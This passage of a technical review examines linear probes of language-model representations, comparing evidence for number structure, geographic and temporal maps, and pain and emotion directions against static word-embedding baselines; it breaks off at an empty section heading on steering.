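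This is because sums within a group wrap around at 1,000. To add 123,700 and 456,600, the network adds 700 and 600 in the last group, writes 300 and carries 1. Each output token is thus a remainder modulo 1,000, which also fixes the remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. A sum that fits in one token never wraps around, so the task does not favour representing numbers on a circle over a line. The pretrained table's 46-point advantage may therefore be specific to single-token addition.

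Fu and colleagues also studied how language modelling puts remainders into embeddings, and found that a strong periodic pattern alone is weak evidence that it has done so. GloVe and fastText embeddings have peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, and so do the raw frequencies of number tokens in text. A peak at period 10 shows that the average vector differs between last digits, but if numbers with the same last digit are scattered widely around their average, the groups overlap and a linear probe cannot separate them.

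For a fair comparison, several models were trained on the same ten billion tokens, and their embeddings were probed for a number's last digit, where guessing gives 10% accuracy. The scores correspond to an accuracy of about 87% for a transformer and 36% for Word2Vec. An LSTM scored near chance, although its embeddings had a stronger period-10 component than the transformer's. These differences are in the embedding tables themselves, so a model's architecture affects probe results even at layer 0 by changing what the table learns.

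They also changed the training text. Replacing the numbers in each passage with a run of numbers from elsewhere reduced the transformer's accuracy to about 36%. Drawing every number at random according to its overall frequency reduced accuracy to chance, although the peaks remained. Readable remainders must therefore come from how numbers occur with words and with one another. This partly explains how embeddings acquire numerical information, a question Wallace and colleagues left open, though it concerns last digits rather than size.

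When both transformers were trained further on addition, the one first trained on the original text learned faster than the one first trained on the randomised text. The two models differed in all their weights, so the faster learning may not come from the embeddings alone.

### Help that depends on the task

Pretrained embeddings don't help with every kind of arithmetic. In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) trained a network on addition modulo 113, a task on which networks often fit the training examples long before they get new ones right. Embeddings made from waves that suit the task removed this delay. Embeddings from an OpenAI text model did not, and neither did one-hot vectors, which only identify the number. A likely reason is that ordinary text favours periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which do not fit remainders modulo 113. However, they did not check which waves the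 text model's embeddings contained.

Useful embeddings can also come from a network that has only partly learned the task. Xu and colleagues trained a small network until it did moderately well on new examples, then used its embeddings to start a larger one, which learned without the delay. In one of their tasks, the label is the product of two inputs, each 1 or −1, hidden among almost 80,000 noisy ones. A network with three hidden units can get at most 75% right, but its first-layer weights pick out the two inputs that matter, and a larger network that starts from those weights can learn the task completely. The small network's accuracy would therefore be a poor guide to how much its embeddings help.

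The random-embedding control can therefore lower a probe's score in two ways. When Ravichander and colleagues replaced GloVe with random vectors, the probe may have lost tense information it had read from GloVe, and the encoder may have lost the help it needed from GloVe to learn about tense. The second loss was probably small, since encoders with GloVe usually scored lower after more inference training. In Zhou and colleagues' addition task, the embeddings contribute almost entirely by helping the network learn what it couldn't learn without them.

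## Place and time in large language models

The remainders in number embeddings come from the way numbers occur in text. A larger claim is that language models represent where places are and when people lived. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) asked whether these models learn only "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or something closer to a model of the world. They tried to extract a literal map from Llama-2, Meta's family of models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

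### Coordinates and dates from Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled six lists of names with known coordinates or dates. They ran every name through the model, stored the vector at the name's last token in each layer, and trained a ridge regression to predict the coordinates or date from these vectors. The scores below are R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions explain, on names the regression was not trained on. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse.

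| Names | Number | Target | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | Coordinates | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | Coordinates | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Coordinates | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.788 | 0.885 |
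| News headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 |

The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. A small neural network scored barely higher than the linear probe. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models represent space and time linearly and have "basic ingredients of a world model".

They also raised a serious objection to their own work, that the probe could score well even if the model represented only which country each place is in. Suppose the model has a separate direction for each country and no other information about location. The probe could learn from its labels that the French direction means 46° north and 2° east, and likewise for every other country. It would then put each place at the centre of its country, using geography it had learned from the labels rather than found in the model.

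To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when training the probe. For each place, they measured the proportion of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random predictions would score 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, the score rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was missing from the training data. The probes tended to put the missing countries in the right direction but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this "weak evidence" that the model itself has learned the feature, and they grant that a hierarchy of regional labels could also explain it. For historical figures, leaving out a century made almost no difference (0.115 against 0.119).

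They also looked for signs that the model uses the information. The activation of one neuron in Llama-2-7B has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Fixing it at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, film and book. When they switched off a neuron sensitive to location, the predictions that worsened most included the word "Europe" after "one of the tallest active volcanoes in".

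### Geography in word statistics

Researchers had found geographic information in word statistics long before Llama-2. In 2009, Louwerse and Zwaan recovered the relative locations of cities with latent semantic analysis, which compresses counts of the words in each text. Gupta and colleagues in 2015 and Konkol and colleagues in 2017 used regression to predict facts such as coordinates from Word2Vec vectors.

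Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, compared Word2Vec with the language models BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 on 3,527 cities and 249 countries and territories. They trained probes to predict each place's coordinates and compared the error in kilometres with that of a baseline probe trained on shuffled coordinates. For cities, the error of a small neural network was 67% below the baseline with Word2Vec and 59% below it with BERT-large. With a linear probe, the reductions were 50% and 56% respectively. For countries, BERT-large did better than Word2Vec with both probes. The average errors were 2,500 to 5,000 km. Liétard and colleagues concluded that the language models contained little more geography than Word2Vec. Word2Vec had the advantage of more training data, at least 100 billion words compared with about 3 billion for BERT.

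Gurnee and Tegmark knew of this work and criticised the earlier studies of word statistics for using only a few hundred well-known cities and finding weak correlations. They criticised Liétard and colleagues for testing models with no more than 345 million parameters. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, also applies the complaint about a few hundred cities to Liétard and colleagues, but it does not fit their data. However, using a larger language model does not replace the comparison with Word2Vec, and Gurnee and Tegmark did not test any static embeddings on the names in their own datasets.

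There is also a theoretical reason to expect coordinates in static embeddings. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, whose result for continuous quantities came up with Word2Vec and GloVe, assumes that the probability of two words occurring together depends on the distance between them on some scale:

Pᵢⱼ = Pᵢ Pⱼ C(distance between i and j)

Here Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the separate probabilities of the two words, and C is a function of the distance between them. For years or places, C would normally fall with distance. If the scale is evenly spaced, the components of the word vectors are then waves along it. In the simplest case, a cycle such as the months with an exponentially falling C, a wave of frequency k has an amplitude proportional to 1/√(1 + σ²k²), where σ is how far apart two words can be and still often occur together. The slow waves are therefore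 the strongest, and they show only roughly where a word belongs. A linear probe can combine the waves to predict a year, and each faster wave it includes makes the prediction more precise.

### Static vectors for the same names

Barenholtz reran the probes for places worldwide and historical figures with static vectors in place of Llama-2's activations. Barenholtz kept the same names, training and test split, and type of probe, and represented each name by the average of its words' GloVe, Word2Vec or fastText vectors. Barenholtz also probed Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B, a smaller open model, and reproduced the published Llama-2 scores to within about 0.01. The same paper also reruns probes of pain and emotion with static vectors.

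Probing GloVe shows how well a probe can do with fixed word associations alone, and hence whether a good score on Llama-2 is evidence of anything more. This control differs from the one for sentence encoders because Llama-2 did not start from GloVe embeddings, so they cannot be the source of its geographic information.

| Vectors | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average over the name | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
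| Word2Vec, average over the name | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 0, last token | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 0, average over the name | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Pythia-2.8B, selected layer | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Llama-2-7B, selected layer | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Barenholtz chose the layers without using the test names, and this selected layer 24 of 32 for Llama-2-7B in both tasks. Static vectors explain about half the variance, and Llama-2 explains 0.28 to 0.41 more of it than GloVe does. The greater length of Llama-2's vectors doesn't account for this difference, because they still scored 0.86, 0.87 and 0.76 when Barenholtz reduced them to 300 dimensions, the length of the GloVe vectors.

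Some of the associations are easy to recognise. GloVe vectors for the names of eastern places are closer to those for British spellings such as "centred" and "learnt", while vectors for the names of western places are closer to those for "ucla" and "purdue". A probe can combine many such associations to estimate longitude, even though none of these words specifies one.

It is less clear how much of the static score comes from associations that GloVe learned. Garg, who also ran the Othello-GPT controls described earlier, trained a probe only on the two- to four-character sequences in each name. It scored 0.61 for places worldwide and 0.60 for historical figures, slightly above fastText, the best of the static averages, which scored 0.59 and 0.57. A probe trained on about 30,000 labelled places can learn from the labels that certain name endings are common in Poland. Some names also include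 the state or province, because Gurnee and Tegmark wrote places that came with one in the form "Iowa's Dallas County".

A random-embedding control would separate the two sources, but Barenholtz does not report one. On average, about half the variance can be explained without a language model, but without that control it is uncertain how much comes from word associations.

### Names of several tokens

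Layer 0 is a poor baseline for Llama-2 because Gurnee and Tegmark probe only the last token of each name. At layer 0, the Caspian Sea, the Black Sea and the North Sea all have the same vector, that of the token "Sea". Most names lose information this way, since 97% of them have more than one token with Pythia's tokenizer, and the median is three.

Part of the gain from layer 0 to layer 24 therefore comes from attention bringing information from the rest of the name to the last token, as it would have to for any task. Averaging the input embeddings of all the tokens gives the probe the rest of the name without attention. This raises the score for year of death from 0.31 to 0.52, but latitude only from 0.49 to 0.53 and longitude from 0.56 to 0.60. Llama-2's upper layers still score 0.26 to 0.35 higher than the averaged embeddings, so access to the whole name explains little of their lead over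 layer 0 on coordinates and somewhat under half of it on year of death.

However, averaging tokens cannot capture that "New" and "York" together name one city, and many tokens are word fragments with no useful associations of their own. The upper layers might do better because they identify the place a name refers to and then retrieve what the training text associated with it.

### One vector for each place or person

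To test this, Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives every Wikipedia article a single static vector. Training fits each vector to predict which words appear around links to its article and which other articles are linked with it. Each entity vector contains the associations of one particular place or person. The next table covers only the 89% of places and 63% of figures that have vectors.

| Vectors | Latitude / longitude (R²) | Median error (km) | Year of death (R²) | Median error (years) |
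|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of word vectors | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

The vectors in the first two rows come from the same text and training, so the gains of 0.13 to 0.18 come from having a vector for the entity instead of vectors for the words in its name. On year of death, the entity vectors are statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2-7B (the 95% interval for the difference is −0.04 to 0.05). On coordinates, they match Pythia-2.8B.

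The entity vectors match Pythia only in R², which squares the errors and so gives large mistakes great weight. Pythia's median error is less than half that of the entity vectors. Pythia must place most names fairly accurately and a minority very badly, while the entity vectors give an approximate position for nearly every name. One would expect approximate positions from regional associations, but Pythia places a typical name more precisely than that.

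The entity vectors have another advantage over the averages as evidence. Letter sequences and words recur across names, so a probe can learn their meaning from its labels. But the probe has never seen the vector of an entity in the test set, and if entity vectors were random, it could do no better than predict the mean label. The scores of 0.79 and 0.80 must therefore come from what Wikipedia2Vec learned.

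One objection to this baseline is that a language model has to work out which entity a name refers to, while the entity vectors are already matched to entities. The United States has 31 Washington counties, so someone has to match a name to the right article before looking up its vector. Barenholtz accepts this and calls the baseline an existence proof, meaning that once the entity is known, fixed associations are enough for most of the probe's performance. Llama-2 therefore identifies entities and the baseline does not, but that ability is different from having a map. Many of the names also come from Wikipedia, and the words around a link to a historical figure may well include a date.

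### Countries and centuries

The next question is what the extra accuracy of the language models consists of. Barenholtz first measured how much of each target varies between groups:

η² = variance of the group averages / total variance

Country explains 96% of the variance in latitude and 97% in longitude (η² = 0.96 and 0.97), and century explains 99.6% of the variance in year of death (η² = 0.996). An "oracle" that predicts each place's coordinates as the average for its true country in the training data has an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. An oracle given only the true century has an R² of 1.00 for year of death, after rounding.

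R² on these data therefore measures almost entirely how well a probe sorts places by country. Even perfect predictions of every location would score only 0.04 higher than the country oracle on latitude. To measure how well a probe locates places within countries, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from the predictions and from the true values, and correlated the remainders. The oracle scores zero on this measure because it predicts the same point for every place in a country.

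Within countries, the correlations for latitude and longitude are 0.06 and 0.05 with GloVe, 0.20 and 0.12 with Pythia, and 0.35 and 0.23 with Llama-2-7B. Within centuries, no model's correlation exceeds 0.12. Barenholtz concludes that the language models outperform GloVe mostly because they sort places into the right country and historical figures into the right century, which richer word associations could also do. Places in the same country and people from the same century share institutions, languages and vocabulary, but these are little help in locating a place within its country or a person within their century.

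The low correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Llama-2's median error for all the figures is 95 years, so it could hardly put people from the same century in order, whether it encodes century labels or a slightly imprecise timeline. The same applies to places within countries smaller than its typical error of about 760 km. Under the theory of waves, static vectors also encode coarse position more strongly than fine position, even though the theory includes no group labels.

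The low correlations within countries may also be partly due to the probe. Since 96% of the variance in latitude lies between countries, a probe trained on the whole world gains little by ordering places within them. In a later test, Barenholtz removed country membership from Llama-2's activations and trained a new probe, which reached correlations of 0.55 and 0.53 within countries, against 0.35 and 0.23 before. The activations therefore contain considerably more about position within a country than the first probe extracted.

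### Whole continents and periods

A random split of the names tests the probe on new places in countries already in its training data, so Barenholtz also left whole continents out of training. Every kind of vector then scored below zero, which is worse than guessing the average. Over all five continents, Llama-2-7B scored −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, GloVe scored −0.52 and −0.89, and the entity vectors scored −0.03 and −0.68.

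This result removes a possible argument for a map, but it is not strong evidence against one. Without the Americas, the probe has almost no training places in the western half of the range of longitudes, so it has to extend a straight line far beyond its data. If the model encodes position in waves, or as points on a sphere, a linear fit to one part of the world need not hold in another. Leaving out a single country requires much less extrapolation, and the probe did better than random in that test.

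The results for time are more favourable to the language models. Barenholtz divided the figures by year of death into five periods of about equal size and left out each in turn. The overall scores were 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, compared with −0.11 for GloVe and −0.27 for the entity vectors. The loss in score comes mostly from the earliest and latest periods, where the probe again has to extrapolate.

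The period from 1600 to 1814 is a better test, because the training data include people from before and after it. Always guessing the average year of the other figures would miss by about 300 years. Llama-2's median error was 97 years, about the same as with a random split. If the model represented each century only by a separate label, the probe could not do this, because it would never have learned what the labels for the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries mean. The representation must therefore place these people between their predecessors and successors to some extent. But GloVe's median error was 183 years, also well below 300, so averaged word vectors contain a rough timeline too.

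### Removing what static vectors predict

Barenholtz then asked whether Llama-2 and the static embeddings contain the same information. Let A be the table of activations, with one row per name, and S the table of static vectors for the same names. The test has three steps:

1. Fit a ridge regression on the training names that predicts A from S. Its weights form a matrix B, and SB is the part of the activations that the static vectors predict.
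2. Subtract this part, which leaves A − SB.
3. Train a new probe for coordinates or year of death on what is left.

Step 2 removes a third or less of the variance in the activations, but Llama-2's score for coordinates falls from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, depending on the static embedding and the coordinate. The score for year of death falls from 0.78 to between 0.29 and 0.33.

Two null controls test whether any removal would have lowered the scores as much. One removes random directions that account for the same share of the variance, to check whether the drop comes from the amount removed. The other repeats the three steps with the static vectors assigned to the wrong names, to check whether the drop comes from the regression itself. Neither control changed the scores much, so the loss depends on matching each name with its own static vector.

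However, the size of the loss tells us almost nothing new. In ordinary least squares, A − SB is uncorrelated with S, so their contributions add up:

R²(A and S together) = R²(S) + R²(A − SB)

This is exact only when one fits and scores the regressions on the same data, but it should hold roughly here. Barenholtz found that appending the static vectors to the activations raised R² by at most 0.01, so the left side is close to Llama-2's own 0.88. Subtracting GloVe's scores leaves 0.41 for latitude and 0.35 for longitude, and subtracting Word2Vec's leaves 0.34 and 0.31. These differences are close to the range Barenholtz measured after the removal. Conditional probing would also give them as Llama-2's contribution beyond the static vectors. A model that had learned its geography from an atlas would lose about as much R² from the removal, provided its activations also contained GloVe's information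 about location.

Barenholtz also points out that Llama-2 and GloVe both contain country membership, so removing one from the other cannot show whether they share anything beyond it. The next experiment therefore removed from the activations everything that a regression could predict from each place's country or each figure's century. R² fell to 0.01 or less. Even a perfect map would score only about 0.04 for latitude on this test, because only 4% of the variance in latitude is left once the countries' averages are removed. With a correlation of 0.55 within countries, R² should be about 0.55² × 0.04, or 0.01, as observed.

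The correlations within groups are more informative at this stage. Barenholtz removed from the remaining activations whatever the static vectors could still predict, apart from group membership. Llama-2's correlations within countries fell from 0.55 and 0.53 to 0.46 and 0.39, while removing random directions left them at 0.54 and 0.52. Within centuries, the correlation fell from 0.13 to 0.03. So the static vectors share some of Llama-2's ordering of places within countries and most of its very weak ordering of people within centuries. Most of the ordering within countries remains after the removal, so averaged word vectors do not account for it, at least linearly.

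### A map or richer associations

Barenholtz argues that accurate probes and success on new names do not show that language models have a model of the world, without claiming that they lack one. The evidence supports this. An R² of 0.88 for coordinates is not enough to show that a language model has a map, because knowing the country alone gives 0.96, and fixed associations of the right entity give 0.79.

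The statement that every representation orders places poorly within countries is harder to accept. Barenholtz did not use Gurnee and Tegmark's list of places in the United States, which would have tested it directly. A probe trained on that list scores 0.80 with Llama-2-7B and 0.86 with Llama-2-70B, while Garg's probe of letter sequences scores 0.46 on the same names. Position within a country is therefore easy to read from Llama-2 when the probe is trained on one country, and spelling explains only part of the result.

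The same question arises on a smaller scale, whether this is a map or a set of labels for states. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) introduced a probe that searches for functions of location or date that the activations encode linearly, instead of fixing its target in advance. In Llama-2-7B, it found features that look like labels, some for many individual states and others for decades. But when Gurnee and Tegmark left out one state at a time, their error measure for Llama-2-70B rose only from 0.121 to 0.188, still far below the 0.5 of random predictions, so the states must also have some arrangement relative to one another.

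At the scale of a single city, the language models show little advantage over letter sequences. For New York, Garg's letter sequences score 0.33, which is higher than Llama-2-7B's 0.22 and within the margin of error of Llama-2-70B's 0.36. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that large enough models might form detailed maps of individual cities, but their score for the largest model may reflect borough names and street numbers.

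The two readings may be less distinct than participants in the debate assume. If words for nearby places occur together more often than words for distant ones, a system that only compresses these statistics ends up with vectors arranged by location. One could call the result a set of associations or a low-resolution map, and a probe's score cannot distinguish between the two descriptions. Llama-2's clear advantage over the static vectors is its precision, with a median error less than a third of that of the entity vectors. This could come from better associations learned from far more text, or from some further computation of position.

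Causal experiments, which Barenholtz's comparison does not cover, show that the model uses some of this information. Modell added vectors that shifted Llama-2-7B's activations along the curve where it encodes release dates, and this moved the model's answers about songs, films and books towards chosen years. This goes further than Gurnee and Tegmark's work on a single neuron. But a model could also answer "1974" by using a bundle of associations with the 1970s, so evidence that the model uses the information does not establish what that information is. Modell's experiment also covers only time, not place.

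Barenholtz tested no model above 7 billion parameters and acknowledges that larger models may do more than sort places into countries. Garg's comparison includes the published scores of Llama-2-70B. The 70B model accounts for 77% of the variance that letter sequences leave unexplained for places worldwide and 58% for historical figures, compared with 70% and 46% for the 7B model. The share rises more for headlines, from 21% to 54%. However, letter sequences are a different control from static vectors, and these 2026 tests still use a model family from 2023.

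Barenholtz proposes testing names in passages that give them a location or date that conflicts with what the name and its usual neighbours suggest. If a passage described a town called New Marseille on the coast of Alaska, the average of the name's word vectors would still point towards France. A model that put the town in Alaska would at least be using the description to override the name. Words such as "Alaska" in the passage would need a separate control, however.

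## Pain and emotion in large language models

Two studies from 2026 used linear directions to argue that language models represent pain and emotion, and both found that adding such a direction to a running model changes its behaviour. If these directions are anything like pain or feeling, they could matter for model welfare as well as safety. Barenholtz reran the decoding part of both studies with static vectors, averaging the vectors of the words in each text, as with the place names.

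### A direction for pain

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) studied 25 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They wrote 200 short descriptions of situations, twenty in each of ten categories, all ending in "I feel:". Five categories describe pain in a broad sense (physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive). The other five are controls that have something in common with pain, and they include fear, anger and bodily sensations that don't hurt. "The knife slices into my finger" is a pain sentence, and "The footsteps behind me get closer" is a fear control. A second set covers the same categories with a fixed template in which only one or two key words change.

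The pain direction is a difference of averages,

v = average of h over the pain sentences − average of h over the control sentences

where h is the model's activation at the last token. Tagliabue and colleagues then remove from v the main directions along which the control sentences differ from one another. A sentence's score is its projection onto what remains, so the method is a very simple linear probe.

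They measure the separation by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly drawn pain sentence has a higher score than a randomly drawn control sentence. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Unlike accuracy, the AUC requires no threshold and does not depend on how many sentences are in each group.

Independent reviewers of the study tested keyword counts and similar surface features on the same sentences. The best reached 0.73, and the reviewers concluded that the separation is not lexical. But a keyword count can use only words that occur in both the training and test sentences, and 200 short sentences have few words in common. Static vectors can also use words related to those in the training sentences, as they did for the tense of unfamiliar verbs.

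| Vectors | Pain against controls, natural sentences | Pain against controls, templated sentences | Pain against intense positive experiences | Pain against everyday statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword counts | 0.73 | 0.67 | – | – |
| GloVe | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Word2Vec | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| fastText | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 25 language models | 0.91–1.00 | 0.85–0.94 | separate in all 25 | separate in all 25 |

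On the natural sentences, static vectors fall roughly halfway between keyword counts and the median language model, which scores 0.98. An AUC of 0.85 is therefore no evidence that a model represents pain through anything more than word associations. The models' lead over static vectors might be such evidence, but it is much smaller than their lead over keyword counts.

### Pain, fear and sadness

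Tagliabue and colleagues also wanted to show that the direction is specific to pain. Its cosine similarity with the direction for fear averages only 0.12, and with the direction for negative emotion 0.21. As they acknowledge, these low values come partly from how they built the direction. Let P, F, E, W and B be the average vectors for pain, fear, negative emotion, bad states of the world and bodily sensation, all measured from the neutral average. Before the removal step, the pain direction is

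P − (F + E + W + B)/5

and its dot product with the fear direction F is

P · F − (F · F + E · F + W · F + B · F)/5

The subtracted terms are mostly positive because fear resembles the other unpleasant categories, so the similarity will be low even if P and F have much in common. When Tagliabue and colleagues measured every direction from the neutral sentences instead, the similarities rose to 0.58 and 0.77. With static vectors, the similarity for fear also rises, from between −0.01 and 0.05 to between 0.54 and 0.61.

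Static vectors also score sentences that describe an injury as painless well below the pain sentences, as the language models do. An average of word vectors cannot apply "no" to "pain", so a low score does not show that a model has understood the negation. Words that usually accompany numbness may be enough to lower the score.

The language models do better at separating pain from intense positive experiences, where the static vectors reach an AUC of only 0.66 to 0.71. The static vectors probably do poorly because none of the five controls is both intense and pleasant, while subtracting fear and negative emotion removes much of the unpleasantness from the direction. The remaining direction may mostly reflect words for strong personal experience, which also apply to great joy. The language models separated the two with the same controls, but the paper gives no AUC for them on this test, so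 the size of their advantage is unknown.

The models also differ from static vectors in how much the pain direction overlaps with sadness, with a cosine of 0.38 against 0.10 to 0.19. This is less clearly an advantage. The pain sentences include grief and humiliation, so a good representation might well place them near sadness, but a direction specific to pain should overlap less with sadness.

### The authors' reply

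In the third version of their paper, from 31 October 2026, Tagliabue and colleagues ran their own static baseline, which they credit Barenholtz with inspiring. Its AUCs of 0.84 to 0.88 agree with the earlier ones. They argue, however, that a difference in meaning is enough to separate two sets of sentences, and that static vectors don't reproduce other properties of the pain direction.

Most of these properties come from 420 short conversations in which a user mistreats the model, describes their own suffering, or says something neutral. The table gives average scores in standard deviations.

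| | Language models | GloVe (100) | GloVe (300) | Word2Vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to the model | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Suffering of the user | −0.60 | 0.03 | −0.12 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Difference | 1.03 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.16 | −0.44 |
| Pain sentences with "I" | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Pain sentences with "he", "she" or "they" | −0.07 | 1.15 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
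| Cosine between directions from natural and templated sentences | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The table shows that the models' scores depend on context, including who is in pain, which an average of word vectors barely captures. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that "statistical correlations between words alone cannot account for these properties". The test does not fully support that conclusion, because averaged static vectors are only a lower bound on what word statistics can provide. A language model also learns which words tend to follow others in a given order.

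This could explain the last row of the table. Tagliabue and colleagues read the activation just after "I feel:", where the model is about to predict a word. Two sentences with different vocabulary may both make "hurt" a likely next word, and their activations should then be similar. When Tagliabue and colleagues convert the pain direction from the natural sentences into word predictions, it promotes words such as "hurt", "shame" and "worthless". An average of the embeddings of the words already in the sentence contains no such prediction.

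### Tests that keep the wording constant

Scenarios with nearly constant wording are a stronger test, because their static vectors are nearly the same. Tagliabue and colleagues rewrote 60 hostile messages so that users directed the hostility at themselves, turning "You're an idiot" into "I'm an idiot". The pain score fell by 0.39 to 0.51, depending on the type of message, while fear and negative emotion fell by only 0.10 to 0.22. The change of target therefore affects the pain score. But Tagliabue and colleagues point out that users who berate themselves also sound as if they are suffering, which lowers the score on its own.

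It is also unclear whose harm the direction tracks. The difference between harm and the other speaker's suffering is 1.07 with the usual roles, and it hardly changes (0.98) when the assistant mistreats the user and the researchers read the activation just before the user replies. The difference also persists when the text presents the next speaker as a talking teapot. The direction may therefore track harm to whoever speaks next, a possibility Tagliabue and colleagues leave open.

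Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, held the wording fixed more strictly. He took 20 insults and threats and presented each one as addressed to the assistant, as something the user is about to say to a coworker, or as something the user's partner said to the user. From each score he subtracted the average for neutral requests in the same framing. With averaged static vectors, the words of the framing would cancel:

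(framing + insult)/n − (framing + request)/n = (insult − request)/n

Here each term stands for the sum of its word vectors, and n is the number of words, assumed equal for the insult and the request. Ferrara also divides by the spread of the neutral requests, which removes most of the effect of n. Static vectors would therefore give almost the same result for all three targets.

At the late layers where Tagliabue and colleagues had extracted the direction, insults aimed at the assistant scored lower than those aimed at a coworker, by 4.1 standard deviations in Llama-3.1-8B, 15.1 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.9 in Qwen2.5-32B. When Ferrara rebuilt the direction at every layer, harm to the assistant clearly scored highest in only 3 of 32, 6 of 28 and 15 of 64 of the same models' layers, respectively, mostly early or middle ones. So the direction does contain contextual information about who is the target,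 but the claim that harm to the model scores highest holds only at some depths. Ferrara used a single set of 20 sentences, so other wordings might change these numbers.

### Emotions that the stories do not name

The emotion study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, by Sofroniew and colleagues, examined Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hollowell (2026) describes its design in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*. Claude wrote 12 short stories for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, 205,200 in all. For each story, the researchers averaged the model's activations from the 50th token onwards. The vector for an emotion is the average over its stories minus the average over all stories, after a removal step, similar to the one for pain, that uses neutral dialogues.

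Claude's prompt banned the emotion's name and its direct synonyms so that the vectors would reflect concepts and not words, but the stories could still use related words. Barenholtz cites the original paper's example of a story for "desperate", about a man who faces arrest, has lost his job and has been left by his wife. Words for arrest and unemployment often occur near "desperate" in ordinary text, so they are likely to score highly on its direction. A story's score is the average of its words' scores, as with the bag of words, and the ban removes only the scores of the banned words.

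Sofroniew and colleagues did not release their stories, so Barenholtz used 709 stories from an independent replication. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote these from the same prompt, and they covered only 12 emotions. Barenholtz built the directions from stories on three quarters of the topics and tested them on the rest.

| Static vectors | AUC, direction from stories | Correct emotion out of 12 (%) | AUC, direction from the emotion's name | Correct emotion out of 12 (%) |
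|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.84 | 41.5 | 0.75 | 27.7 |
| Word2Vec | 0.87 | 48.4 | 0.78 | 33.0 |
| fastText | 0.88 | 51.1 | 0.80 | 31.4 |

Always choosing the most common emotion would be right 11.2% of the time. The directions in the last two columns come from comparing the vector for an emotion's name, such as "desperate", with the vectors for the other eleven names, without using any stories. They identify the emotion about three times as often as that baseline, even though the writer of each story was not allowed to use the emotion's name.

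Barenholtz found the same in text that people wrote without any ban. Static vectors reached AUCs of 0.79 to 0.82 on Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions. Removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the AUCs by only about one point.

The comparison does not include a language model's score on the 709 stories, so it cannot show how much better a model would do. The replication may also have been easier for static vectors than the original was. Twelve emotions are easier to tell apart than 171, many of which are near-synonyms, and a smaller model may write in more stereotyped language. Still, the result shows that banning the emotion's name does not sufficiently control for word associations.

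Matched texts are a stricter control, but they do not fully solve the problem. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) provides 192 short scenes that evoke an emotion without naming it, each paired with a neutral version that has the same characters and setting. In one scene, a father finds that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund; in the neutral version, he finds that the fund has grown by four per cent. Sentiment scores from a word list still differed between the two groups, because the emotional scenes contained words such as "died" and "withdrawal". Keeman's checks with two word lists and a trained classifier show that emotion words are absent. A baseline using static word embeddings would test whether the remaining vocabulary is enough to separate the pairs.

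For his replication, Hollowell generated 205,200 new stories with Claude and ran them through Gemma 2 27B, a model without assistant training. With token embeddings alone, the emotions already formed recognisable families, and their main axis correlated at 0.48 with human ratings of each emotion's pleasantness. At layer 31 of 46, the correlation was 0.72. The correlation for arousal, meaning how activated or calm an emotion is, rose from 0.18 to 0.67. Most of the information about arousal thus comes from the later layers, which incorporate context, though Hollowell found the arousal axis only in the late layers and with all 171 emotions included.

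Sofroniew and colleagues also used graded scenarios, in which one quantity changes while the wording stays nearly the same. Barenholtz considers these and the steering experiments the most promising places to look for evidence about the model itself. An invented example shows why. In "The ambulance is five minutes away", changing "five" to "fifty" makes the situation more frightening. In "The storm is five minutes away", the same change makes it less so. An average of static vectors shifts by the same amount in both sentences,

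(v_fifty − v_five)/6

so its fear score must rise in both or fall in both. A model whose fear score rises in one and falls in the other has combined the number with what it refers to.

### What steering can add

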